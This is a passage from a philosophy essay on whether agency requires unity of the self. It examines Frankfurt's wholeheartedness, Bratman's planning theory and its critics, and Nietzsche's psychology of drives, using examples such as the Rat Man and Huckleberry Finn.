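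Frankfurt could reply that Sergio would be happier still if he loved David wholeheartedly. Perhaps he would, but to love David that way he would have to stop minding that David is bored by his ideas. If he has good reason to mind, his mixed feelings are an accurate response to David, who is fun to be with but doesn't share his interests.

### Holding together through a life story

Some philosophers agree with Frankfurt that it is bad for a person to lack unity, but think that a life story can unify an ambivalent person. Consider a woman who emigrated at twenty and has never been able to say which country she would rather live in. She can tell her life story as that of someone who belongs to both places. That story explains why she took one job and refused another, and why she spends her summers where she was born. She might even be wholehearted about her ambivalence, in that she wouldn't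 want to lose either attachment.

But we can tell a coherent story about almost anything. We can tell one about Korsgaard's example of Jeremy, a student who drifts from his desk to a bookshop to a bar, and he still gets nothing done. So the emigrant's story unifies her only if it also guides what she does next. If it does, Frankfurt can say that she has settled how to live with her two attachments, and that only which country she loves more remains unsettled. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that wholeheartedness no longer requires her to side with one attachment over the other.

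### The Rat Man

Velleman has a different worry, that trying to be wholehearted can make people ill. He discusses a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who kept doing things and then undoing them, or thinking something and then contradicting it. Freud traced these symptoms to a conflict between the man's love for his father and his violent hatred of him.

Freud thought the man's illness came from the way he dealt with his hatred, so the diagnosis doesn't support Frankfurt in the way it first seems to. The man remembered his hostile thoughts but insisted that they were mere "trains of thought" and not wishes, and he directed the anger at Freud and at himself. He assured Freud that his worst thoughts were foreign to him. He also described a criminal act that he clearly remembered committing but didn't recognise himself as the author of.

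Velleman thinks this is uncomfortably close to Frankfurt's remedy for ambivalence, which is to side with one motive and cast out the other. In his view, the Rat Man should have accepted that he both loved and hated his father. When we are angry with someone we love, letting the anger mix with our affection helps, because anger kept separate stays as strong as ever. Velleman suspects that we admire wholeheartedness partly because our own hostility frightens us and we want to believe our love is safe from it.

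As Velleman acknowledges, Frankfurt doesn't recommend repression. The Rat Man hid the meaning of his hatred from himself, whereas Frankfurt would have had him reject the hatred consciously. Frankfurt even says that we can learn a good deal about what is going on in our minds from the impulses we disown. He could add that the Rat Man never achieved wholeheartedness, so the case shows at most that a failed attempt at it can do harm. Velleman doubts that conscious rejection would have been much healthier, but he relies on common sense, and Freud's interpretation of one patient isn't strong evidence about what makes people ill.

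Still, Velleman seems right about the Rat Man's hatred. The father in Frankfurt's example does well to disown his sudden wish to kill his son, because it has nothing to do with their relationship. But the Rat Man's anger was part of his long relationship with his father, and a son who disowns anger like this also loses sight of what he was angry about.

Lippitt (2015) argues in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man* that one important kind of forgiveness, both of others and of oneself, contains an ambivalence that is hard to reconcile with an ideal of wholeheartedness.

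### Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to show that people can act well without inner agreement. Huck, a white boy in the American South, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he is helping to steal Jim from his owner, so he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says white and lets them suspect there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

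In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim. In their time together, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him to protect Jim although he never concludes that he ought to. His considered judgment is wrong, and his action responds to better reasons than the judgment does.

Huck has sided with his conscience and regards his reluctance as a failing, so he isn't ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense. He resembles the reluctant smoker who gives in. By Frankfurt's test his will isn't free, and by Watson's test he acts against his values. Nevertheless, he behaves much better than he would have by living up to them.

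A defender of unity can accept all this and still say that Huck acted well without governing what he did, and that a boy who does right only when his resolve fails may not do so next time. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder answer the charge of luck by arguing that an action reflects on a person according to how deeply its motive fits with the rest of his character, whether or not he approves of it. If Huck's fellow feeling runs deeper in him than the morality he was taught, his lie wasn't an accident. On this account, how much credit Huck deserves depends partly on a unity in his character that he doesn't know he has.

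Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter that would give Jim away, then tears it up and decides that he will go to hell instead. He now stands behind his loyalty to Jim, though he still thinks it wicked. Frankfurt could count this as Huck's own free choice, but on Watson's account Huck is still acting against his values.

### Which claim about unity survives

If unity means wholeheartedness, these cases count against the strong claim that all agency requires unity. Sergio stays with David and Huck lies to the armed men, and both are plainly things they do.

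The middle claim, that full agency requires unity, is harder to judge. Huck isn't a counterexample to it, because his lie is a good action that he arguably doesn't govern. The parent is a better test. Suppose she can't say whether her friendships or her evenings with her children matter more. She thinks about both, decides to go home, and stays on the train while still wishing she were at the bar. It is hard to see why she governs this action less than a woman who has stopped caring about her colleagues. So full agency doesn't require wholeheartedness. It does seem to require that she decide what to do and not reconsider at every station, because otherwise she would be no better off than the first creature.

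The weak claim that wholeheartedness is a merit is the only one left, and it is true only in some cases. Wholeheartedness is a merit in someone who wants to be rid of a craving for cigarettes, but it would be a fault in Agamemnon if he achieved it by no longer caring about his daughter.

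## Bratman: plans as what holds an agent together over time

The parent on the train home still wishes she were at the bar, but she has stopped considering whether to go back. Michael Bratman would say this is because she has formed an intention, which he takes to be a different kind of state from a desire, however strong. He has been developing the idea since *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and he uses "intention" and "plan" almost interchangeably.

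### What an intention adds to a desire

Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, illustrates Bratman's theory with a drive to San Francisco. The driver can take Highway 101 or 280, and her values don't determine which, so she just has to pick one.

Suppose she has an appointment in the city at one o'clock and the drive takes an hour by either road. She likes the hills along 280, but she would also like to see a friend who works beside 101. At breakfast she picks 280, so she can stop thinking about which road to take. When she remembers at ten o'clock a good bakery on 101, she doesn't start comparing again, although she would if she heard that an accident had blocked 280. Her choice also gives her new problems. She has to leave by noon, or by eleven if she wants an hour for lunch on the way, and she needs to find somewhere to eat near 280. It also rules out some solutions, such as lunch with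 her friend.

By half past ten she has booked a table, moved a phone call to the afternoon and told her friend that she'll see him next week. Either road was as good as the other at breakfast, but switching to 101 would now mean undoing all of this. Bratman calls this a snowball effect, in which the early steps of a plan give a person new reasons to continue with it, as when someone buys a nonrefundable plane ticket.

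Her liking for the hills did none of this. Until she chose, it was one consideration among others and didn't commit her to leaving at any particular time.

### Norms for plans

Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, names three norms that planners are subject to.

- **Consistency.** A person's plans must be such that she could carry out all of them together if her beliefs are true. It isn't enough to check them in pairs. Someone with two free hours can fit in any two of three one-hour errands, but she can't rationally plan to do all three.
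- **Means-end coherence.** If she plans to do something and believes that she won't manage it unless she now settles on some further step, she must either plan that step or give up the original plan. She can leave other details open until they matter.
- **Stability.** Once she has settled on a plan, she needs a special reason to reopen the question.

The norm of consistency applies to intentions but not to desires. The driver can want to take both roads, and the parent can want to be in two places at half past seven, without being irrational. But intentions control what a person does, so if she has two that she can't carry out together, she is bound to fail at one of them, and her other plans will rest on something that isn't going to happen. Bratman therefore asks for much less unity than Frankfurt does. The parent can be as ambivalent as she likes about her friends and her children, as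 long as she doesn't plan to be with both at once.

### Policies about one's own desires

Some plans are open-ended and cover many occasions, such as a plan to catch the ten past six every Thursday. Bratman calls these plans policies. Some of them are self-governing policies, which settle how much weight a person will give to her own desires when she deliberates. Millgram compares these to rules a university department might adopt before hiring someone, such as giving a lot of weight to an applicant's field, using affirmative action only to break ties, and ignoring rank.

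Likewise, the parent might have a policy of giving her children's bedtime more weight on weekdays than her colleagues' company, and of giving no weight to her wish to annoy her boss. On Bratman's account, this policy settles how much each side counts, regardless of how strongly she feels about either, whereas on Velleman's account her desire to act in accordance with reasons added its strength to one side of the conflict.

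The policy is one more state that she finds in herself, so Bratman has to explain why it represents where she stands. Frankfurt's higher-order desires led to a regress at this point. Bratman answers that such policies last for years, organise a person's other plans and, on theories of identity like Parfit's, provide many of the links that make her the same person over time. She must also be satisfied with the policy, which for Bratman means that it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies. He needs only a motive that this person doesn't in fact disown, whereas Velleman looked for one that nobody could disown.

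The policies are ordinary plans with an unusually wide role, so this account doesn't need a ruling part of the soul. It doesn't need people to agree about value either. The parent may think that a friend who weighs these things differently is making no mistake, and that the facts about what matters leave her some choice, as they did with the roads. She makes that choice by adopting her policy.

Millgram objects that Bratman never properly argues that a policy speaks for me because it holds me together. A cover holds a book together, but the words on it needn't be the author's, and police forces hold states together without speaking for them. Millgram also imagines a daydreamer who spends his summers planning how he would use a fortune. One of his rules is to give generously to any university willing to name a professorship after something embarrassing. This policy lasts for years and conflicts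 with nothing else in his life, but it is only a fantasy.

Bratman has a fair answer to the first of these objections. Self-governing policies bind a life together, but they also settle what counts as a reason within it, which a police force doesn't do for a state. The daydreamer's policy holds very little together, since it has never guided a choice.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that someone can have stable intentions without the resulting action being fully attributable to her. His example is an unwilling addict who plans. She might arrange on Monday to buy the drug on Friday and stick to the arrangement all week. If she also has a policy of giving her craving no weight, Bratman can say that she acts on a stable plan that doesn't represent where she stands. A plan's stability therefore isn't enough for agential authority, which has to come from policies about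 how much weight to give one's desires.

Millgram also worries that people can't take a policy seriously if they adopted it only because they needed some policy or other. His example is a professor who goes along with a department's resolution to ignore candidates' strengths in history, while privately thinking those strengths matter. The professor is only playing a part. But he disagrees with the resolution, whereas the driver has no objection to taking 280. Someone who chooses arbitrarily between two good options can still stand behind her choice.

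### Why stick to a plan?

Bratman's first defence of the norms is that they are useful to beings with limited time and attention. Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), mentions a student, Timna, who plans to study for the next couple of hours and so needn't consider seeing a film, going to the gym or working a restaurant shift. Plans also let people rely on one another, and on what they themselves will do later in the day. A being that could weigh every option instantly and without effort, which Bratman calls a "frictionless deliberator", would need plans much less.

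This explains why it is good to be a planner, but not why anyone should follow a plan when she would do better to reconsider. Rule-utilitarians, who judge acts by rules that have good consequences overall, face the same difficulty. If a rule against lying is good only because of its effects, it is hard to see why anyone should obey it when a lie would do more good. Critics accused rule-utilitarians of worshipping rules, and Bratman wants to avoid a similar objection to his account of plans.

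Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by treating the norms as norms on belief. Gilbert Harman observed that someone who intends to do a thing generally believes that she will do it. That is why it sounds like a joke when a man says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. On this view, a person whose plans conflict has inconsistent beliefs about what she will do. Bratman replies that people sometimes misunderstand their own intentions, so their beliefs can be consistent while their plans conflict, and we still think such people irrational. Joseph Raz instead thinks that there is no special norm of taking the means to one's ends, because what matters is whether the ends are valuable.

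Bratman's second defence is that a person who breaks the norms fails to govern herself. He borrows Frankfurt's idea that a person governs her action when it is guided by where she stands. If the parent intends to stay at the bar until eight and also to read a bedtime story at home at half past seven, she has no clear position on how to spend the evening, so nothing she does can be guided by one. If she cares about governing herself, this gives her a reason to make her plans consistent in this very case.

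Millgram doubts that most people care about governing themselves as much as Bratman supposes. They read romances about uncontrollable passion, have children, and take jobs in which someone else decides how they spend their days. He also points out that a battalion commander carrying out someone else's orders can make inconsistent plans, and that this is the same mistake a person can make in running her own life. The explanation ought to be the same too, but the commander may not be governing himself. The first defence covers both cases, since inconsistent plans fail no matter who gave the orders.

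### Acting together with oneself

Self-governance over time is the more disputed half of the theory. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and who thinks the two options can't be compared. Suppose he decides to stay, then later changes his mind and leaves without having learned anything new. Bratman calls this shuffling. Each decision expresses something the young man values, so he governs himself on both occasions. But Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less well over the whole period, because the second decision doesn't carry on from the first.

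Bratman supports this by comparing one person at different times with several people who act together, though he doesn't claim that the person is literally several agents. When two people cook a dinner together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each makes detailed plans that fit with the other's. Similarly, a woman might decide in the morning how she will answer certain questions at an interview that evening. She counts on still having the intention when the time comes, and in the evening she fills in the details to suit what she has already worked out. The parallel is only partial, because her evening self can't influence her morning self. The building of a cathedral over several generations is a closer parallel.

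Bratman worked out his account of acting together in *Shared Agency* (2014). His Stanford faculty page also lists *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), which turns to institutions. Groups are a helpful comparison because the members of a philosophy department can keep to a hiring policy while disagreeing about what makes a good philosopher. A policy might likewise organise a person whose values still conflict.

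Temptation is harder for Bratman to explain. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at tonight's party. You know that at the party you will think it better to have more, and that you'd regret it tomorrow. You must then either act against your judgment at the time or abandon your plan, so it seems you can't govern yourself both at that moment and over time.

Bratman solves this by adding a further end, which is to govern yourself over time. At the party, you care about the wine and the company, but you may also care about being someone who carries out their decisions. If you care about this enough, it can change where you stand, so that you now favour keeping to one drink, though it won't always do so. Having yourself tied up in advance, as Ulysses did so that he could hear the sirens, is no substitute, because he manages his later behaviour but doesn't govern himself while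 they sing. The same seems true of the Russian nobleman if his contract holds him to a gift he has come to oppose.

### When sticking to it becomes stubborn

If the goal of governing yourself can make you refuse a drink, it might also make you do something absurd. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, someone offers you a large reward for deciding now to drink a disgusting toxin later. You receive the reward before you are due to drink, and you keep it whether or not you drink. You then have every reason not to drink the toxin, but your wish to follow through on your decisions seems to favour drinking it.

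Bratman replies that a plan extends to the time when you look back on it. You wouldn't regret having stopped at one drink, but you would regret having drunk the toxin, so drinking it doesn't connect you with your later self in the way that self-governance over time requires. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it separates sensible persistence from foolish persistence largely by your later judgment, so your having made a plan matters less than it first seemed to.

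The norm of stability is also milder than it sounds. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, quote Bratman's more exact statement of it from 2012. On this version, you ought to avoid the combination of intending to do something later, remaining confident throughout that your grounds adequately support the intention, and then not doing it. You can comply either by following through or by changing your mind about the grounds. Bratman gives the example of a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law because she has found a conclusive reason to. Sticking to criminal law would just be stubborn, and her larger plan of getting a law degree continues either way.

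*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), an anonymised conference abstract, makes a related criticism. It draws on reinforcement learning, an approach in cognitive science on which agents learn from how the outcomes of their choices differ from what they expected. The abstract argues that this approach casts doubt on Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and switches a person from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. People do often reconsider an end while working out the means. If the driver found that every restaurant near 280 was closed, she might well reconsider which road to take. Bratman can allow this, as long as she doesn't do it every few minutes.

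The norm of stability therefore matters most when the options are equal or impossible to compare, as they are for Sartre's young man. Nefsky and Tenenbaum deny that shuffling is a failure of self-governance even then. They imagine a customer who likes a red shirt and a blue shirt equally. He asks for the red, then the blue, then the red again, and finally the blue. He is indecisive, but he has had one point of view all along, that the shirts are equally good. Going to lunch between changes of mind would make no important difference. They also doubt the comparison with acting together. A person who carries out this morning's decision needn't form a new intention that fits with the old one, because she can keep the one she has.

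They think philosophers who see a special problem here have begun to treat a person's past self as somebody else. If you decide at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch and buy one at noon, you are acting on your own decision. The decision doesn't need to create an extra reason for your action to be autonomous. If it did, you would be eating the burrito partly to preserve your autonomy and not just because it is delicious.

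In *On self-governance over time*, Tenenbaum (2021) accepts Bratman's argument about self-governance at a time and doubts only that it extends to self-governance over time. Bratman (2021) replies in *Planning, time, and self-governance*, denying that his view involves unacceptable "bootstrapping", which would let people create reasons to do something merely by deciding to do it.

Tenenbaum seems to be right about a single change of mind. If Sartre's young man decides to stay, then leaves and fights until the end of the war, it is hard to believe that he governed his life less well than if he had left at once. But if he turns back at every port, he neither looks after his mother nor fights, like the first creature, which never reaches water or warmth. Even harmless changes of mind may have a cost. Sarah Paul, whose view Nefsky and Tenenbaum discuss, argues that someone who keeps abandoning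 her decisions gets evidence that they don't determine what she will do. She may then be unable to rely on them to resist temptation or cooperate with others. These are good reasons for stability, but they belong to Bratman's first defence, which appeals to usefulness.

### When the policies themselves are wrong

Millgram's main criticism in *Segmented Agency* concerns how much of a life such policies can govern. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to take his old doctoral supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making life decisions, and to keep politics out of his career. These policies have served him well. Then he loses his post, his supervisor tells him that things will soon improve, and he hears rumours about what is happening to Jews the government has "resettled". All his policies count against fleeing. If he drops them and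 leaves the country, no self-governing policy guides him, but he is thinking for himself as well as anyone can.

One could reply that he must have some more general policy, such as reconsidering everything in an emergency. Millgram answers that people can't work out in advance what to do about circumstances they can't foresee, so a policy broad enough to cover every case would be either empty or thoughtless. He concludes that human lives come in segments, such as a career or a period in one place, each with its own policies, and that people need some other kind of practical intelligence to move from one segment to the next.

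Concern for his own survival or his family's safety might still guide the professor throughout, so his decision needn't be arbitrary. But he may care about these things without ever having had a policy for weighing them against his career. Millgram's example therefore shows that a person can govern a choice without a policy to settle it. Bratman can accept this, because he offers his theory as a model of one way people govern themselves and leaves room for others. Even so, if Millgram is right, the model fits the settled periods of a life better than the choices that change its direction.

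### Agents that do not plan

As Millgram notes in his review, Bratman allows that a being can be an agent without planning. Bratman also accepts that planners do some things outside any plan, such as scratching an itch. So he rejects the strong claim that all agency requires unity, at least if that means unity of plans. The pigeon pecking seeds and the second creature are both agents. The fourth creature, with its schedule, is closer to a planner, although it has no policy about how much weight to give its thirst.

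Bratman accepts something like the middle claim for planners. They govern themselves only if their intentions fit together well enough to give them a clear position, though their desires may still conflict. This requirement is plausible at any one time. Over time, the arguments support a looser one, since a planner must keep to most of her decisions long enough to carry them out but can abandon some and still govern herself.

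## Nietzsche: the self as an order among drives

Bratman's planner adopts policies about how much weight to give her own desires. Friedrich Nietzsche would say that her drives led her to adopt those policies and not others, and that when she resists one drive, another is behind the resistance. He discusses drives mainly in *Daybreak* (1881), *The Gay Science* (1882) and *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), which consist of short numbered sections, and he never sets out his view of them in one place.

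### Aims that outlast their objects

A thirsty man's desire for water normally ends when he has drunk, but a drive persists after it is expressed. Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, explains this with Freud's distinction between a drive's aim, which is a kind of activity, and its object, which is whatever gives the drive an outlet on a particular occasion. An aggressive drive aims at aggression, and its object may be another motorist in the morning and a cashier in the afternoon. Getting the better of the motorist doesn't satisfy the drive for good.

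A drive also needs no prompting from outside. Someone may want an ice cream only because he has walked past the shop, but an aggressive person is already aggressive and will find something to be angry about on any street.

He finds it because the drive affects what he sees. The cashier is merely distracted, but he sees a snub, which seems to him a good reason to be rude. The drive works through what he takes to be his reasons, so he can act deliberately without knowing why. Katsafanas traces this idea to Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that a lover pursues one particular person because he believes she will make him happier than anyone else could. The drive behind this belief aims at reproduction, which the lover may not want at all. Not every bodily disposition works this way. Riccardi, in *Virtuous Homunculi*, points out that our pupils contract in bright light without our feeling any urge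 or seeing anything as good.

Section 119 of *Daybreak* extends the point to perception in general. A sleeper feels much the same blankets and hears much the same church bells every night, yet on one night he dreams of soaring like an eagle and on another of searching endlessly in the gloom. Nietzsche thinks a different drive was active each night and interpreted the same sensations in its own way, and that something similar happens when we are awake. If somebody laughs at them in the marketplace, one person will hardly notice, another will get angry, and a third will start thinking about the nature of laughter. Nietzsche says there is no essential difference between waking and dreaming, but Katsafanas takes him to mean only that drives colour waking experience, since what we perceive when awake leaves them much less room for interpretation.

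### Who wants to resist the drive?

Korsgaard's Kantian view is that a person can step back from a desire and judge it. This seems to require someone who does the stepping back. Section 109 of *Daybreak* concerns a person who does this with a drive he wants to master. Nietzsche lists six methods, including avoiding opportunities to satisfy the drive, satisfying it only at fixed times, indulging it until it becomes disgusting, and associating it with a painful thought. He then argues that we don't choose to have the wish to master a drive, choose the method, or determine whether it succeeds. In his view, the intellect is "only the blind instrument of another drive", a rival of the one that torments us.

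Suppose the parent at the office door resolves to give up her evenings at the bar and takes a longer way to the station to avoid passing it. She would say that she is resisting a temptation, but Nietzsche would say that one of her drives, perhaps for her children's affection or for a reputation as a good mother, is working against another. She takes the winning side to be herself because she is conscious only of the struggle's outcome, as *Against Focusing on the Internal Conditions of Nietzschean Greatness* (Mollison 2023) explains.

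Korsgaard could grant that a drive prompted the resolution but insist that the parent still has to judge whether it is a good one. Katsafanas answers for Nietzsche by adapting an example from the philosopher Iris Murdoch. A mother who dislikes her son's wife steps back from the dislike, asks whether it is justified, and concludes that it is, because the young woman is vulgar and brusque. But the young woman seems vulgar to her only because the mother is jealous. Her reflection has left the jealousy in place and made it harder to detect.

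In Murdoch's own version, the mother suspects that she is jealous and snobbish, looks again, and comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple. Nietzsche can say that she looked again because she wished to be fair, which is one more motive, but her reflection still corrected her view. Katsafanas agrees that on Nietzsche's account conscious thought affects what people do, though gradually and never from a position outside all their motives. So the mother can examine her jealousy with the help of her fairness, and perhaps her fairness with the help of another motive, but she can't put all her motives aside at once and then choose among them.

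Nietzsche thinks grammar encourages us to believe in a chooser separate from the choosing. We say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did, although the flash is all there is. "I decide" misleads us in the same way. In section 12 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he rejects the idea of an indivisible soul but keeps the word "soul", suggesting that the soul may be a "society constructed out of drives and affects", where affects are emotions and feelings. Unlike Plato's soul, this society has no part whose natural job is to rule.

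In section 19 of the same book, Nietzsche applies the idea to willing, which he says is a unity only as a word. It contains sensations, a commanding thought and, above all, an "affect of command", a feeling of superiority over something in oneself that must obey. A man who forces himself out of a warm bed both gives the order and carries it out, but he forgets his second role. When he gets up, he feels that his order was enough to make it happen, much as a ruling class takes credit for the successes of the whole community. His experience of being in charge is real, but on this account it comes from one part of him prevailing over others and does not require a further person inside him to issue the command.

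### Commanding without little persons

If drives command, obey and evaluate, they look like small agents. Explaining a person by a crowd of small persons explains nothing, which was McAleer's worry about the parts of Plato's soul. Riccardi distinguishes two mistakes. One is to credit a part with something only the whole can have, as when someone says that a region of the brain is in pain. The other is to explain an ability by positing a part that already has it. Nietzsche mocks Kant for something like the second mistake. Kant asked how we can make a certain kind of judgment, and Nietzsche says Kant's answer amounts to saying that we have a faculty for making such judgments.

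Nietzsche's unpublished notes from the mid-1880s invite the objection, since they describe the body as an alliance of living beings that all feel, think and will. Riccardi doesn't take these notes as Nietzsche's settled view, because they concern tiny organisms or cells and don't mention drives, which the published books treat as the basic parts of the self.

Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick read the political language of Nietzsche's published books literally. They hold that one drive outranks another because the second recognises the first's right to win, not merely because the first is stronger. To avoid treating drives as persons, they compare them to apes, which have ranks without conscious beliefs about their standing. Riccardi replies that even apes perceive and feel, which is too much to attribute to a drive. He also doubts that apes can respond to reasons as such, which Clark and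 Dudrick's idea of legitimate authority seems to require.

Riccardi prefers David Hume's idea that a master is simply someone with the power, through force or agreement, to direct what another person does. Ken Gemes gives an example of how one drive could have such power over another. Someone sees a fairly large animal nearby. Hunger would direct his attention to the quickest way of reaching it. But if his drive for survival is stronger, his attention goes to the quickest way of escaping, and none is left for planning how to eat the animal. The drive for survival can have this power over hunger without knowing that hunger exists.

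Feelings are another means of control. Nietzsche writes in *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) that society turns the "liveliest drives" of the criminal type against him by associating them with suspicion, fear and dishonour. Each time his aggression stirs, so does his dread, which holds him back. Riccardi says the criminal eventually experiences these drives as foreign to him. Riccardi concludes that a drive dominates others if it can reliably command a person's attention and cause the feelings that check them. Nietzsche calls this arrangement, in which some drives rule and others serve, an order of rank.

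In a related reply to the objection, Katsafanas says that a drive doesn't evaluate anything on its own, but an animal evaluates things because its drives make some features of the world stand out. Stern (2015), in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives*, doubts that this gets rid of the small agents, because making something stand out can itself be an intentional act, as when a writer italicizes a phrase. But hunger can make food stand out just by making a person quicker to notice it, without anything inside him first seeing the food and deciding to show it to him. Stern is more convincing about what Nietzsche wrote, since section 333 of *The Gay Science* says that drives know how to make themselves felt by one another and how to hurt one another. The objection therefore counts against some of Nietzsche's statements, but a psychology of drives can do without them.

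Riccardi's version has a different difficulty, because it ranks drives by their power, and an addict's craving may overpower everything else in him. Mollison (2023), in *A Leibniz-Informed Approach to Nietzsche’s Drive Psychology*, objects that a recovering alcoholic can feel strongly drawn to drink without valuing it, and that facts about which drive prevails cannot establish what anybody ought to do. Mollison borrows an alternative from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who held that the same events can be described from outside, as causes and effects, and from within, as the pursuit of ends. Because every drive has an aim, it can succeed or fail by a simple standard, even if no person is there to apply it. An amoeba adjusts its pursuit of its aims to its surroundings without being a little person, and Mollison thinks that drives can respond to things in the same limited sense.

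Mollison also tentatively suggests that a drive's aim could become a person's value if the drive rules and enlists other drives for long enough that its way of feeling becomes habitual. The person then holds to that aim even when another impulse is momentarily stronger. This resembles Bratman's idea that a policy represents where someone stands partly because it has organised her life for years. It has a similar weakness, because a craving can organise an addict's life for decades while she goes on hating the craving.

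### Approval that survives knowledge

Katsafanas thinks Nietzschean unity does not consist in some drives dominating others. A craving for drink can subordinate everything else in a struggling alcoholic, but nobody takes this as a model of agency. Nietzsche derides people who become the victim of some detail of themselves, and on Katsafanas's reading, he presents the composer Richard Wagner as disunified even though a dominant drive controlled Wagner.

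Katsafanas proposes that unity is agreement between a person's reflective view of what she does and the drives that move her. She is unified in an action if she approves of it and would still approve if she knew more about the drives and feelings that produced it. She is disunified if her approval depends on her ignorance. Nietzsche describes many such people, including a scholar who believes he serves only the truth but is also moved by a taste for self-denial, and a Christian who believes he acts from compassion but is enjoying his power over those he helps.

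Suppose the parent goes home and approves of doing so because she thinks she is acting out of love for her children, when in fact she is mostly afraid of what the neighbours will say. She is unified if she would still approve after learning this, and disunified if she would not, however peaceful she feels now. To be unified, she needn't have discovered her motives or even thought about them.

Nietzsche says that "nothing is rarer than a personal action", because what people do usually expresses a class or an environment. Katsafanas reads him as holding that only unified actions are genuine and the rest is mere behaviour. Nietzsche is more plausibly making a version of the middle claim, that an action fully counts as someone's own only if she is unified in it. Katsafanas's reading sounds like the strong claim that all agency requires unity, but the parent who goes home out of fear of the neighbours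 still goes home, and knows that she is doing so.

Katsafanas's definitions of unity and disunity both apply only to a person who approves of what she does. Huckleberry Finn lies to protect Jim and despises himself for it, so he counts as neither unified nor disunified, though he is clearly divided. Like Frankfurt's test of satisfaction, the definitions also seem to count as unified an addict whose craving has worn him down, provided that he approves of his life and knows what moves him.

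Katsafanas's account also relies on reflection, which Nietzsche thinks the drives influence. A fanatic who learned that resentment fed his faith might decide, out of resentment, that resentment is good. Katsafanas can accept that the fanatic is unified, because he thinks Nietzsche requires more than unity of a free person, who must also trace where her values came from and assess them by the standard of will to power. Nietzsche doubts that many people can do this.

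### Decadence and the rule of one drive

Nietzsche uses "decadence" for a condition in which a person's drives no longer work together as a whole. In *The Case of Wagner* (1888), he illustrates it with literary decadence, in which single words stand out at the expense of the sentence, and single pages at the expense of the book. His best-known example of a decadent person is Socrates, whose drives, on his account, were close to anarchy until Socrates mastered them by making reason a tyrant. Nietzsche grants that this worked but considers it another symptom of the illness: "To have to fight the instincts—that is the formula for decadence."

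A person can have a firm order of rank among his drives and still be unhealthy. Mollison's paper on greatness explains the difference between a healthy order and an unhealthy one using a note from 1884, in which Nietzsche says that the highest human being would have the greatest number of drives, each as strong as he could endure. These drives would conflict strongly and yet be bound together, as Nietzsche thinks they were in Shakespeare. A ruling drive can bind the others by repressing them or by using them for its own ends. Mollison's example is a scholar with a strong sex drive, who could live in celibacy and have to keep fighting that drive, or fall in love with people whose minds interest him, so that it serves his intellectual drive. Nietzsche's own model is Goethe, who "disciplined himself to wholeness" by taking in as much of his nature as he could.

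A ruling drive can put another drive to use because a drive has no fixed object. Drinks with her colleagues satisfy the parent's love of company, but inviting other families round at weekends might satisfy it just as well and would also be good for her children. The four creatures can't redirect their needs in this way. Each need can be relieved at only one place on the strip, so they can at best take turns.

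Drives can remain in conflict even when they are put to work. Mollison suggests that in Nietzsche's great individuals the tension is among the subordinate drives, and that the ruling drive makes use of it. For example, a novelist's tenderness and cruelty might always be at odds, and her books might be better for it. Nietzsche says that a weak person's deepest wish is for the war within him to end, whereas a strong person finds it a stimulus to live. Frankfurt considers ambivalence a disease of the will, but his view is less opposed to Nietzsche's than it looks. He requires only that the novelist be of one mind about what she identifies with, and she isn't ambivalent about writing.

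A person ruled completely by a single drive is the hard case for any account based on rank. Nietzsche describes fanaticism as a kind of hypnosis of the senses and the intellect, which overfeeds one point of view. Riccardi interprets this as a bad allocation of resources, in which one drive takes up all of a person's attention. By Riccardi's own account of dominance, though, the fanatic has as clear an order of rank as anybody could. Like Plato's tyrant, he is also coherent in his choices, but most of his drives have no outlet. To call him unhealthy, Nietzsche needs a further standard, namely how much of the person the ruling drive uses. A fanatic can fall far short of this standard for living well while keeping firm, even excessive, control over what he does.

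Plato could object that Nietzsche's Socrates is not the Platonic ideal, because in the just soul reason rules with the agreement of the other parts. Plato and Nietzsche would still disagree about whether reason has a special right to rule, since Nietzsche thinks that in Socrates reason was just one more tyrant.

It is also hard to know which kind of order a person has. Mollison argues that introspection is too crude to detect it, and that we should judge greatness by what people achieve. Achievement may be a good measure of greatness, but it is a less helpful guide to unity, since the celibate scholar might write excellent books too.

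### Several theories of the drives

Stern thinks all of these interpreters are looking for a consistent account of drives that isn't there, because Nietzsche contradicts himself about what drives are, how much we can know about them, and how they relate to conscious thought. Commentators like to use hunger as their example, but Stern finds it only once in the published works, where Nietzsche treats it as an unusual drive. Nietzsche also names drives for doubting, for research and for "gentle sunlight and little talking". He calls revenge a drive in one place, a feeling in another, and the result of a feeling in a third. He says that people's own drives are largely unknown to them, but he confidently describes the drives of famous dead people.

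The contradictions about conscious thought matter most for the question of unity. Stern finds four positions:

- Drives often overrule deliberation. In section 129 of *Daybreak*, deliberation is one important motive among several. Stern compares it to a semi-final, whose winner must still play the other motives in the final.
- Drives manipulate deliberation, so that the reasons a person finds are the ones that suit the drive.
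- Deliberation has no effects. Someone who says "I will" and then acts is like a man who wills the sun to rise at dawn and thinks he has made it do so.
- Deliberation is nothing but drives, in a certain relation to one another.

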